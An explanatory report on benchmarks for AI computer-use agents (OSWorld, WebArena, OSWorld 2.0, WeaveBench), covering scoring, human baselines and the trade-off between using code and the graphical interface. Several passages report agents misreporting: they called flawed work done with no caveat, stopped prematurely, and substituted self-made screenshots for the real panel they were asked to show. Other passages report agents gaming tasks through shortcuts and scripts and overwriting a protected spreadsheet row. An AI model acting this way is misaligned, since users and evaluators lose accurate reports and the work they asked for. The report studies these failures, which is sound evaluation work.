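# Benchmarks for Computer-Use Agents: Design, Scoring and Disclosure

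## How computer-use agents work and how a benchmark tests them

A computer-use agent is an AI model with software that lets it see a computer's screen and operate the computer. A person asks it in ordinary language to do a task, such as adding page numbers to a document, and the agent does it in the same programs people use, including browsers, spreadsheets, mail clients and image editors. Most of these programs have a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people click.

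A benchmark for such agents is a set of tasks and a way of deciding whether each attempt succeeded. Developers run a model through the tasks and publish the share it completed. Most of them report results on OSWorld, which a group led from the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that people completed 72.36% of its 369 tasks and the best AI model completed 12.24%. Leading general-purpose models passed the human figure in early 2026, a few months after two smaller companies reported that their own agents had done so.

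### The loop

An agent works in a cycle. It receives the instruction and an observation, a description of what the computer currently shows, and responds with an action, such as a click at a certain point. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the action, then takes a new observation and sends it to the model. The cycle repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or uses up its step budget, the largest number of turns it may take.

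Xie and colleagues describe the cycle as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. It consists of the possible states of the computer S, the observations O, the actions A, a transition function T: S × A → S, and a reward function R: S × A → [0, 1]. At step t the agent receives observation o_t and produces action a_t. The action moves the computer from state s_t to s_{t+1}, and the agent then receives o_{t+1}. The process is "partially observable" because an observation may not show the computer's full state. For example, a screenshot of a spreadsheet leaves out the rows below the edge of the window and the contents of the other sheets, so the agent must scroll or click to see them. The reward comes only at the last step. It is 1 for success, sometimes a fraction for partial success, and 0 otherwise.

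At each turn, the model receives only the history that the harness sends it. In the 2024 experiments, this was the three most recent observations and actions, with a limit of 15 steps. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) used a fuller history in *OSWorld-MCP*. The model writes a thought, an action and a short summary of its reasoning at each turn, and the harness includes the summaries in later turns.

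In 2025, computer-use agents could need tens of minutes for tasks that take a person a few minutes. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that calls to the model for planning and reflection account for most of the delay, and that late steps in a long run can take three times as long as early ones.

An agent may consist of more than one model. XLANG Lab, which maintains the *OSWorld* benchmark, divides agents on its project page into general models, specialized models trained only for computer use, and "agentic frameworks" that combine several models. In a common framework, one model plans the work and another finds the exact spot on the screen to click. The score then reflects the whole system, not just the planning model.

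### What the agent receives

The observation closest to human experience is a screenshot of the whole screen. The model must locate a button from the pixels and give its coordinates.

An accessibility tree is a structured text list of the items in a window. Operating systems and browsers produce it for assistive software such as screen readers. For web pages, *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of browser tasks, describes each entry as an element's role (such as a link), its text and its properties. The raw desktop tree in OSWorld ran to millions of tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes, so Xie and colleagues filtered out some elements and kept only the tag, name, text, position and size of the rest.

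Browser agents may also receive the page source, the HTML code that the browser uses to build the page. The browser arranges that code into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). WebArena offers all three views. Its accessibility tree is a compact subset of the DOM.

Some harnesses mix these. With Set-of-Marks, the harness draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and the model names a box in place of coordinates. Xie and colleagues gave the same models different inputs and recorded the share of OSWorld tasks each completed:

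| Input | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 5.26% | 5.03% | 5.40% | 2.42% |
| Accessibility tree only | – | 11.36% | 4.81% | – |
| Screenshot and tree | 12.17% | 11.21% | 5.10% | 4.41% |
| Set-of-Marks | 11.77% | 4.59% | 7.79% | 6.72% |

The accessibility tree more than doubled the scores of the two OpenAI models but did not help Gemini, whose score fell from 5.40% to 5.10%, a difference of one task. GPT-4 got the highest score, 12.24%, from the tree alone. Xie and colleagues still expected screenshots to work better in the long run, because many programs support accessibility trees poorly and screenshots don't need that support. Developers have largely moved to screenshots. OpenAI, for example, describes its 2026 OSWorld result as one from screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

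An agent that has both inputs can still act on things that are not there. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) logged 1,258 commands that eight blind users gave to an agent over three weeks. At every step, they gave the model a screenshot, an interface tree and the recent history. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands. In about a quarter of its unsuccessful runs, it tried actions that the current screen did not support, such as clicking a control that did not exist.

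### What the agent can do

The basic actions are those a person performs with a mouse and keyboard. In the original OSWorld setup, the agent writes them as Python code for pyautogui, a library that controls both devices. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks at that point on the screen, `write('text')` types, and `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` copies. Three special actions let the agent wait for a slow program to catch up (WAIT), declare the task finished (DONE) or declare it impossible (FAIL). Because the actions are code, an agent can use a loop to press a key fifty times in one step.

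WebArena adds browser actions, such as opening a tab or going to a URL. It also lets the agent click an element by choosing its ID number from a list, so the agent doesn't have to work out the element's screen coordinates.

An agent can also bypass the GUI by typing commands in a terminal (a text window for running programs) or writing a script (a short program that performs many operations at once). Epoch AI, a research organization, inspected every OSWorld task and estimated that about 15% need only a terminal. In another 30%, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. In one task, the agent must fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet range with the value of the cell above. A person would do this with the mouse or a formula, but an agent can edit the file with a few lines of Python and receive the same credit.

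An agent can also make a tool call, which is a request to a ready-made function that the harness provides. Jia and colleagues give the example of installing an extension in the code editor VS Code, which takes at least four GUI steps or one tool call. The difference is larger for longer tasks. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes two agents that put a spinning logo video on a slide in Impress, LibreOffice's presentation program. One used menus and dialogs, and took 10 steps to set the background color, 13 to style the text, and 14 to insert the video and type its position. The other ran code inside LibreOffice and did all of this and saved the file in three calls, though it also made calls to learn how the functions work and to check the result.

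Many current models can operate a computer both through its graphical interface (GUI) and by writing code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a model that writes code to drive a browser and also issues mouse and keyboard commands in response to screenshots. A "computer use" score may therefore reflect skill with a GUI, skill with code, or some mix of the two, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

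### The four parts of a benchmark

To test an agent, evaluators need a starting state, an instruction, a harness and a checker.

OSWorld keeps its starting states in virtual machines. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, with its own operating system and files, so an agent's mistakes cannot damage the real machine underneath. Evaluators can save its state as a snapshot and return to it before each attempt. Xie and colleagues wanted tasks to begin in the middle of someone's work, with files open and windows arranged, and they prepared 302 distinct starting states. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how this setup can fail in a task to paste an image "where my cursor is located". The setup program presses the down arrow eight times to place the cursor, but if the word processor has not finished loading, the cursor ends up in the wrong place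 and the task is broken before the agent begins. Browser benchmarks use websites instead of a desktop. WebArena runs its own copies of websites, which scripts reset to the same condition each time.

The instruction is usually a sentence or two of everyday language. The harness adds directions that apply to every task. In a copy of the OSWorld tasks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets, these directions allow up to 200 steps and require the agent to act without asking for confirmation.

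The checker is the program that decides whether an attempt met the task's conditions. In OSWorld, one function fetches the evidence, such as a saved file, the browser's cookies or a program's settings, and another compares it with what the task required. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 comparison functions. Checkers in WebArena can also check a website's database or compare a written answer with the correct one.

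Thirty of the 369 OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the agent earns credit on them by reporting that it cannot do the task. One asks the agent to turn a raw photograph into a JPEG in the image editor GIMP, and another asks it to switch the language of the Chrome browser to Korean. The task files mark both as infeasible.

### One task from setup to verdict

A simple OSWorld task reads: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The harness starts an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine with a presentation open in Impress, and sends the agent the instruction and a first observation.

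Suppose the agent works from screenshots. It finds the column of small slide previews, clicks the second-to-last one, then holds down Shift and clicks the last to select both. It copies them with Ctrl+C and pastes them with Ctrl+V. The next screenshot shows whether two new slides have appeared. If they have, the agent answers DONE. If the click missed and only one slide was selected, the agent can see that, undo the change and try again. A few wasted steps don't lower the score if the agent stays within its budget.

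A spreadsheet task in the Hugging Face copy shows how the checker handles an office document. Before the run, the setup program downloads a workbook into the virtual machine and opens it. After the run, a short routine brings the LibreOffice window to the front, waits half a second and presses Ctrl+S, so that an agent that did the work but didn't save it can still pass. The checker then fetches the saved workbook and a reference copy, compares their pivot tables, and checks that cell A1 holds the right words in bold white on blue. The same procedure can also check the slides, using a reference presentation that already contains the duplicates.

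The checker looks only at the final state, so, as Epoch AI notes, an agent isn't penalized for reaching the target through an unexpected series of actions. This is fair to unusual but valid methods, though it makes the result depend heavily on the reference file. The instruction doesn't specify whether the copies should follow the originals as a pair or each sit beside its own original, so someone had to decide which arrangements count.

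### From small web pages to whole desktops

Earlier tests were much smaller. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) introduced MiniWoB++, which extended MiniWoB, a 2017 set of synthetic web pages. Each page measured 160 by 210 pixels and contained a small task, such as ticking the named checkboxes or forwarding a message in a simulated inbox. The paper's agent could only click on page elements and type strings taken from the instruction. It received +1 at the end for success and −1 for failure. After training on a few demonstrations per task, it reached 99% on the inbox task and 100% on the basic checkbox task, so the easier tasks soon left little room to measure improvement.

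Other researchers recorded people using real websites and scored a model on whether it predicted the person's next action. Xie and colleagues object that this method assumes one solution per task and penalizes correct alternatives. WebArena addressed this problem in 2023 with working websites that an agent could explore freely: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, all modeled on real ones and filled with real data. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks, while people completed 78.24%.

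OSWorld extended the approach from the browser to the whole computer. Its tasks cover office programs, email, a media player, image and code editors, and the operating system, and 101 of the 369 tasks involve several applications. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly, so the maintainers allow evaluators to leave them out. Many published scores are therefore based on 361 tasks.

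### The human baseline

The 72.36% was achieved by computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the programs before. Their median time was about 112 seconds per task, though a good number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. (In OSWorld 2.0, the 2026 successor, a skilled person needs a median of roughly 1.6 hours per task, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.) The students scored between 70% and 75% in each group of applications, while GPT-4 ranged from 3% on tasks that used several applications to 27% in the code and image editors.

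Xie and colleagues did not analyze why people failed. Epoch AI assumes the causes were a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks. The figure therefore reflects how newcomers perform on an imperfect test, and someone who uses LibreOffice every day might well do better.

AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) reported a score of 76.26% in October. Simular (2025) reported 72.6% that December and called its agent, which runs several agents and selects the best, the first to pass the human level. Single general-purpose models followed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7%, according to heise online's *GPT-5.4* article, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% in March 2026. On a 361-task run, each task is worth about 0.28 points, so Simular's lead over the students was less than one task and GPT-5.4's was nine or ten. By the end of September 2026,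 the highest score listed by Steel.dev, which tracks public results, was 86.1%, about fifty tasks above the students.

However, the agents and the humans took slightly different versions of the test. In July 2025 XLANG Lab fixed about 300 reported problems in the tasks, checkers and infrastructure and named the result OSWorld-Verified, which Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* announcement describes as an in-place upgrade. The lab and OpenAI both took their human figures from the lab's original 2024 paper. Clearer instructions and fairer checkers would probably have raised the students' score as well.

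## Which abilities the benchmarks measure

Tasks in the main computer-use benchmarks range from finding one button in a screenshot to hours of work across several programs. An agent that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the tasks required.

### The main benchmarks

The narrowest tests measure whether a model can locate a single control on the screen, an ability researchers call grounding. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a model receives one screenshot and a short instruction and must point to the matching icon, button or menu item. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, describe ScreenSpot-Pro as 1,581 instructions, each paired with a screen element, from 23 professional desktop programs. They note that a model can pick the right spot and still choose the wrong action, such as a left-click where the task needs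 a right-click.

An agent must also notice what its actions changed. To test this, Pillai and colleagues showed eight families of models the screen just before and after a recorded action and asked what the action was. The best F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 when there are none, was 0.96 for clicks but 0.76 for drags. In a second test, the models had to put three shuffled screenshots from one recording in order, and the best model succeeded 65.1% of the time.

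Neither kind of test can replace a test of whole tasks, because small errors add up. If an agent got 99% of its actions right and could never undo a mistake, it would finish about 74% of tasks that take 30 actions and 5% of tasks that take 300. Real agents do better because they can often recover, but only if they notice that something went wrong.

Web benchmarks test whole tasks inside a browser. Online-Mind2Web sends agents to 136 live websites, whereas WebArena uses copies. *Computer-use leaderboards*, a table kept by the agent vendor Yutori, lists a human-judged success rate of 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web in August 2026. *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, from another vendor, Browser Use, reports a lower top score on that company's own live-web tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 80.0% of them, 12 points more than the next model, at a cost of $580.87 for 100 tasks.

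Yutori lists Claude Fable 5 as the leading single model on the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified in August 2026, with 86.0%. Systems that add more software around a model have scored higher. *Chinese Agent Tops OSWorld* (Zhao, 2026) reported that month that an agent from a company in Zhejiang province had reached 90.2%. Among other desktop benchmarks, MacAgentBench uses macOS, and MyPCBench gives the agent a computer that already holds one person's history and logged-in accounts. For phones, AndroidWorld covers 20 real Android apps, according to Steel.dev.

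Professional software appears in several newer benchmarks. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 114 tasks in eight areas of work, including 3D design, data analysis and server administration. Every task requires both the GUI and typed commands or code. OSWorld 2.0 also includes programs for engineering drawing, circuit design, video editing and medical imaging.

| Benchmark | Size | What the score counts | Top score listed in 2026 |
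|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 instructions | Controls located correctly | – |
| WebArena | 812 web tasks | Tasks completed | – |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 live-web tasks | Tasks completed, as judged by people | 97.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 desktop tasks, or 361 without Google Drive | Tasks completed | 86.0% for a single model |
| MacAgentBench | 676 Mac tasks | Tasks completed on the first attempt | 73.7% |
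| MyPCBench | 184 personal-assistant tasks | Tasks with a perfect result | 62.0% |
| AndroidWorld | Tasks in 20 phone apps | Tasks completed | – |
| WeaveBench | 114 professional tasks | Tasks scoring at least 0.8 out of 1 | 41.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 long tasks | Tasks with every checkpoint met | 20.6% at launch |

The scores come from Yutori, whose table has no entry for ScreenSpot-Pro, WebArena or AndroidWorld. Yutori warns against comparing scores across benchmarks, because the environments, step budgets and grading methods differ.

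An agent's score can depend on the unit of measurement, even on the same tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and uses judge models, checked against human annotations, to decide which ones an agent has met. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% this way and 83.4% on OSWorld. Some of that difference may come from valid routes that skip a subgoal. The subgoals still help developers find the cause of a failure, such as whether an agent typed the wrong text or clicked the wrong place.

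### What OSWorld tasks require

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after the July 2025 repairs, when the best scores were close to 70%. One reviewer inspected every task and recorded whether an agent could complete it with a terminal alone, whether scripts could replace much of the intended clicking, and whether the task had a serious error. A second reviewer gave another opinion on a random sample, and the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed. Epoch AI estimated these percentages by reading the tasks and did not run agents to test them.

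Most of the tasks are short, with a median of six actions. Filling the background layer of an open image with green, for example, takes six. Only about 12% of tasks take more than 20. One of these, which takes 104, is to mark a set of multiple-choice exam papers and enter the detailed results in a spreadsheet.

In some of the 15% of tasks that need only a terminal, the user wants a command, such as one to force-quit a frozen word processor "from the command line". In others, a person might well have clicked instead. Scripts can replace much of the clicking in the further 30%, many of which are spreadsheet tasks. Agents sometimes use Python packages for these even when their harness has no separate tool for running code. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two such packages during a task to copy contact details from a set of documents into a table.

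Li and colleagues tested the same point by experiment. They ran GPT-5.5 on OSWorld twice, once as an ordinary agent with screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and once without the screen, using only commands and code. The agent without a screen completed 79.1% of the tasks and the ordinary one 77.3%, a difference of six or seven tasks. The agent without a screen also needed about half as many turns (14.3 per task against 29.0). It did better in GIMP (57.7% against 42.3%) but worse in the word processor (78.3% against 87.0%) and in tasks involving several programs (79.2% against 83.7%).

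These scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboard, because a GPT-5.5 judge model graded both runs in place of OSWorld's own checkers. The judge accepted any route that gave the user the intended result, and people then audited its verdicts. The two runs can still be compared fairly with each other, and the comparison suggests that Epoch AI's combined 45% is a low estimate of how much of OSWorld an agent can do without the GUI. One likely reason is that the agent in the experiment could also control the browser with code.

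Many OSWorld instructions are unclear, and Epoch AI found that guessing the intended meaning was often by far the hardest part of a task. In one task, the user asks the agent to align the first text box to the right on one slide, to the center on the next and to the left on a third. Two reviewers disagreed over whether this meant moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, the "first textbox" was part of a group. The expected answer was to align only the text in the top box. People who knew the software's conventions were less likely to find such tasks hopeless.

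Epoch AI reasons that ambiguity can affect at most 28% of the tasks, because the students in the original study completed 72%. But students could have completed some tasks with unclear instructions by guessing correctly, so the share of unclear tasks may be higher.

About 10% of the tasks have errors serious enough to make them invalid. Some refer to things that the reviewers could not identify, such as an "IMDB Top 30 list". In others, the user asks for advice, but the agent must change something to pass. For example, one user says that Chrome keeps opening an unwanted website and asks what to do. An agent that completed every valid task and failed every invalid one would score about 90%, and the best 2026 scores are already near that. This limit is approximate because an agent can pass some invalid tasks by luck, and XLANG Lab may have repaired others since the review.

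According to Epoch AI, a near-perfect score would show that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux in popular open-source programs. A gap between two models' scores is harder to interpret, because it may come from better guesses about what the instructions mean as well as from skill with the GUI or code.

### Office work from screenshots alone

An evaluator can separate these skills by not letting the agent use code. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent sees screenshots and acts with clicks and keystrokes. It has no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. It also cannot read a spreadsheet from the page source, because Microsoft draws much of the interface as a picture. Most tasks allow 120 turns and two hours. A program checks the saved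 files item by item and gives partial credit.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. They lost most of their points on two tasks that require the agent to follow a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and the other two at least 99.6%. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, including raising the difficulty until a model failed, but found no fair version that separated the leading models on browser use.

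In the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited, misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points. Five of the models, including the relatively small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost points mainly this way and lost none to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

The agents rarely reported these errors. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) ended with the model reporting the work as done and naming no limitation. The models were instructed to finish once they believed the work was complete, so in most of these cases the model had either missed the error or left it out of the report. Running the task again would not always help, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

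Artificial Analysis then gave the models the same files with tools for running code and no browser. The top models scored two to three points higher and cost much less. Terra cost $0.087 per attempt with code and $0.17 in the browser, while Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a separate set of longer banking tasks, Terra cost about 80% less with code.

These results are strong evidence that the leading models of late 2026 can operate ordinary office software by sight. But the agent received a short brief and all the files it needed, and nothing in the task changed while it worked.

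### Longer tasks with hidden and changing information

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 tasks, such as filing a travel claim or applying for a visa document. The information an agent needs is spread across emails, websites, files and earlier records, and it sometimes changes during the task. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

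The gap to 98% is smaller than it appears. Artificial Analysis reports a partial score, which was 54.8% for Opus 4.8, and it also tested a later generation of models. Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen too. The tracker Steel.dev has since listed 32.0% of tasks completed and partial scores above 75%, though it mixes runs on different versions of the tasks.

Completion fell sharply as tasks grew longer. Two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled person, and XLANG Lab combined their estimates and sorted the tasks into five groups:

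| Estimated human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

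None of these four models completed any of the 17 tasks in the longest group, but a model that could complete 10% of such tasks would still fail all 17 about one time in six. The table also leaves out Opus 4.8, the best model at launch. Part of the decline comes from the scoring, because a task has 27 checkpoints on average and one missed checkpoint makes it incomplete.

Short tasks can also be hard for agents. Among tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the agents, meaning that five models earned less than 30% of the credit on average. XLANG Lab attributes this to what the tasks demand, such as closing a window that moves or checking an edited video by eye.

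To describe such demands, XLANG Lab defined ten types of challenge and marked which of them each task contains. A task can have several. The last two columns give the partial scores of two models on the tasks with each challenge:

| Challenge | Tasks | What the agent must do | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | Match facts from several places, such as a bank record and an email receipt | 52.9% | 52.4% |
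| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | Place, align or measure things exactly | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Implicit-state inference | 43 | Find information the instruction leaves out, such as an employee number in an old report | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | Keep a large set of rows, records or events correct | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | Decide which of several contradictory sources to follow | 48.0% | 51.4% |
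| Multimodal editing | 30 | Edit or check images, video, audio or 3D models | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Tutorial following | 22 | Learn a procedure from a guide, a video or earlier work and adapt it | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| Dynamic environment | 10 | Change the plan when a new message arrives | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Streaming interaction | 6 | Act on a screen that changes between the screenshot and the click | 36.1% | 57.8% |
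| Proactive interaction | 6 | Notice missing or invalid information and ask the user | 52.0% | 43.1% |

A low score in one row does not prove that the named challenge caused the failure. An agent may fail a tutorial task before it opens the tutorial, or pass a timing task without facing the timing problem. XLANG Lab therefore examined the trajectories of three models and gave each task one of three labels for each challenge it contains:

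- **Handled** means that the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it, possibly by a workaround that fits the task. In a visa task, Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate showed $12,000 when the program cost $18,000. It asked the user for a new one and then submitted the application.
- **Blocked** means that the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it. In a purchasing task, MiniMax M3 missed an approval that arrived late, so its final order form was wrong.
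- **Untested** means that the agent never reached the challenge, failed for another reason, or took a shortcut past it. GPT-5.5 passed a browser game by adding a script to the page that read the screen and pressed the keys, so its pass gives no information about its reactions.

The line between a workaround and a shortcut is a matter of judgment, and another group might draw it differently.

XLANG Lab concludes that agents are weakest when they must recover or keep track of information that is not in front of them. It names four challenges: implicit state, many items, conflicting sources and changing environments. The partial scores alone do not support this conclusion, since both models in the table scored lower on tutorial following than on any of the four. The conclusion also depends on the labels and on a reading of individual runs.

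In a purchasing task, a manager posts rules in a team chat, adds an exception, then raises the budget and changes the approved vendor. Agents kept working from the rules they had read first. In a task to claim travel expenses, one agent worked for 493 steps across five applications. It found the employee number in an earlier claim and checked receipts against bank charges, but it submitted the claim with errors in the daily allowance and some images missing, and received 0.76 of the credit.

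Agents were consistently weak at checking their work. XLANG Lab found that they spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from errors and repairing them. A separate annotation of the trajectories found that GPT-5.5 stopped prematurely, leaving work undone or unchecked, in 90 of 108 tasks, and Opus 4.7 did so in 86. This agrees with the 349 attempts that Artificial Analysis found agents had reported as done, although the two groups used different tasks and models.

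### Code or the graphical interface

Agents use code heavily in OSWorld 2.0 as well. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, file edits or direct requests to a program in 77 of the 108 tasks. Opus 4.7 did so in 15 tasks and more often mixed code with clicking.

One view is that using code instead of the GUI is good computer use. Epoch AI considers terminal tasks appropriate in a benchmark of broad computer skills, and a user who wants a spreadsheet corrected may not care how the agent did it. Code is also faster. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of checkable desktop tasks, gives times for 343 tasks that agents can do either way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 141 seconds with commands and scripts and 622 seconds with the GUI, though it completed more of the tasks with the GUI (73.0% against 67.2%). On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that all three command-line agents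 beat all three GUI agents, with a top score of 68.9%, but the 45 tasks were selected to favor commands.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) takes the opposing view, that code hides agents' weakness with the GUI. It argues that "interface-using agents mostly avoid the interface" because they cannot operate it as well as a person. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel room on a website. It read the site's code, found the address where the site sends bookings, and sent the reservation there itself. Steelman Labs sells a product meant to fix this problem, and the published counts do not support its statement that agents bypassed the interface in most tasks. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of 108 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 45, and those counts include forced shutdowns of programs and changes to system settings.

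Still, the scores include at least one clear case of what Steelman Labs describes. Among the challenges in the table, GPT-5.5 scored highest on streaming interaction, where the screen changes before the agent can act. It completed three of the six streaming tasks, including the browser game it passed with a script. An agent that works from separate screenshots should struggle with such tasks, and in the hotel task a moving pop-up window did make agents click where the close button had been.

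The office study from Artificial Analysis suggests otherwise for software whose screens stay still. Its agents could not use code instead of the GUI, and they made almost no mouse or keyboard errors. Steelman Labs wrote in July, before most of the models in that study came out. The combined evidence suggests that the best models still have trouble with moving screens, exact visual work and misread values, and that ordinary clicking and typing are no longer their main problem in GUIs.

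Code has its own weaknesses. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave both kinds of agent the same 440 desktop tasks, starting states and checkers. They restricted the command-line agents to a fixed library of commands for each program, with no scripts of their own. The best GUI agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. The results varied widely by type of work:

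| Type of work | Best GUI agent overall (GPT-5.4) | Best command-line agent overall (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% |
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% |
| Game development | 84.2% | 100.0% |

Commands won in visual design, where many tasks involve shapes, labels and connectors that a command can place exactly. Where commands lost, the usual cause was the library, which could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the checkers tested. After Zhou and colleagues repaired it, the command-line agent completed 69.3% of tasks. They treat that figure as an upper bound because they used the checkers' requirements to decide what to repair.

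Direct edits to a file can also damage it. In the OSWorld 2.0 purchasing task, GPT-5.5 changed the data inside the workbook and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. In a presentation task that called for an animated transition, it produced a series of images that looked similar but that the user could not have edited as slide objects.

Some tasks need both methods. In WeaveBench, an agent may have to read a fault from a program's display and then correct the code behind it. The best combination of model and harness completed 41.2% of the tasks, while no agent restricted to one method completed more than 3.5%. The GUI-only result was low partly because screenshots filled the model's memory before the task ended. Li and colleagues suggest that the GUI holds agents back, since the 3D and design tasks had the lowest scores. But their results are mixed,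 as design was GPT-5.5's best area, at 40.0%.

Whether code is a fair method depends on what the user asked for. In one WeaveBench task, the agent had to reorder the sections of a document using a panel in the word processor and provide screenshots of the panel in use. GPT-5.5 edited the file's contents directly, then took screenshots of dialog boxes it had created instead of the real panel. The judge model gave it no credit. If the user had wanted only the reordered document, editing the file directly would have been reasonable.

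## How tasks and test environments are built

Before the original OSWorld came out in April 2024, its makers spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks in four rounds. Outside groups still found roughly 300 problems, which led to the July 2025 repairs. XLANG Lab concluded that reliable scoring takes far more human work than it had imagined.

Longer tasks need even more checking. A run on OSWorld 2.0 can take hundreds of steps, so a small setup mistake can spoil a lot of work, and a vague scoring rule gives a capable agent many chances to pass without doing the task. To build the new tasks, XLANG Lab collected ideas, filtered them, built an environment for each one it kept, defined the final state to score, and then tested the result.

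### Collecting and filtering ideas

Complete examples of professional work are hard to find in public, because they often contain private data or depend on a company's own software. Most public material consists of beginner tutorials and questions about single problems. XLANG Lab therefore tried four sources of ideas:

- **Trained annotators** produced about 90% of the final tasks. These were a small group of people whom the lab had trained to write tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself, then drafted tasks from Reddit discussions, online guides and their own work. A second annotator reviewed each draft for feasibility, overlap with other tasks and unclear scoring.
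- **Interviews** with practitioners gave good ideas but cost too much to do in large numbers. The practitioners described their work in general terms. They did not share documents or try the finished tasks.
- **Questionnaires** were quick to send out but yielded few tasks. Respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions.
- **A language model** proposed many tasks quickly, but their input files were unrealistic and their steps often had little to do with each other. Agents could also pass some of them by routes the model had not foreseen. The lab used these proposals only as a source of ideas.

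Most of OSWorld 2.0 therefore reflects how well-prepared outsiders understand professional work. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, uses tasks that professionals submit from their own work through a website. Each task then goes through review, implementation and a final check that an expert committee oversees. This should bring the tasks closer to real jobs. However, graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks, according to XLANG Lab, so the benchmark tests computer use less directly.

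OSWorld 2.0 kept a task idea only if it met two conditions. Its difficulty had to come from steps that depend on each other, not from repetition or a string of unrelated jobs. The agent also had to find much of the information it needed in realistic files and records, not in the instruction.

Tasks based on video tutorials had to pass further tests, which project co-lead Mengqi Yuan described in a talk published by the project's sponsor, Snorkel AI (2026). The team started with popular tutorials and dropped any task that an agent could do without watching the video. It also dropped tasks that an agent could complete with a script, as a good programmer often can in the 3D program Blender. It avoided videos much longer than 30 minutes because even leading agents struggle to process them.

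Filters like these lower scores because they remove tasks that agents already do well, and an agent would probably do better on a random sample of tutorial tasks. The rule against scripts had limited effect, since GPT-5.5 still worked mainly through code in most of the benchmark. In one tutorial task, an agent had to recreate an edited video. It used a command-line tool to extract still frames, which showed what was in each shot but not how long the transitions lasted.

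### Building the environment

Each OSWorld 2.0 task opens on a computer that looks as if someone has been using it, with traces that may include open documents, browser tabs, old messages and earlier form submissions. Annotators built these around one user profile and made the names, dates and amounts agree, because a mismatch could make a task impossible or create a second correct answer. They used or adapted real documents where they could, and invented records only when privacy, release or control over the task required it.

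Many tasks also need websites, so the lab built and hosted 31 of its own. Some imitate familiar services, with MailHub standing in for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack and VaultBank for an online bank. Others, such as a portal for insurance claims, serve a single task. The invented names keep an agent from going to the real Gmail after it closes a tab and avoid trademark and phishing concerns.

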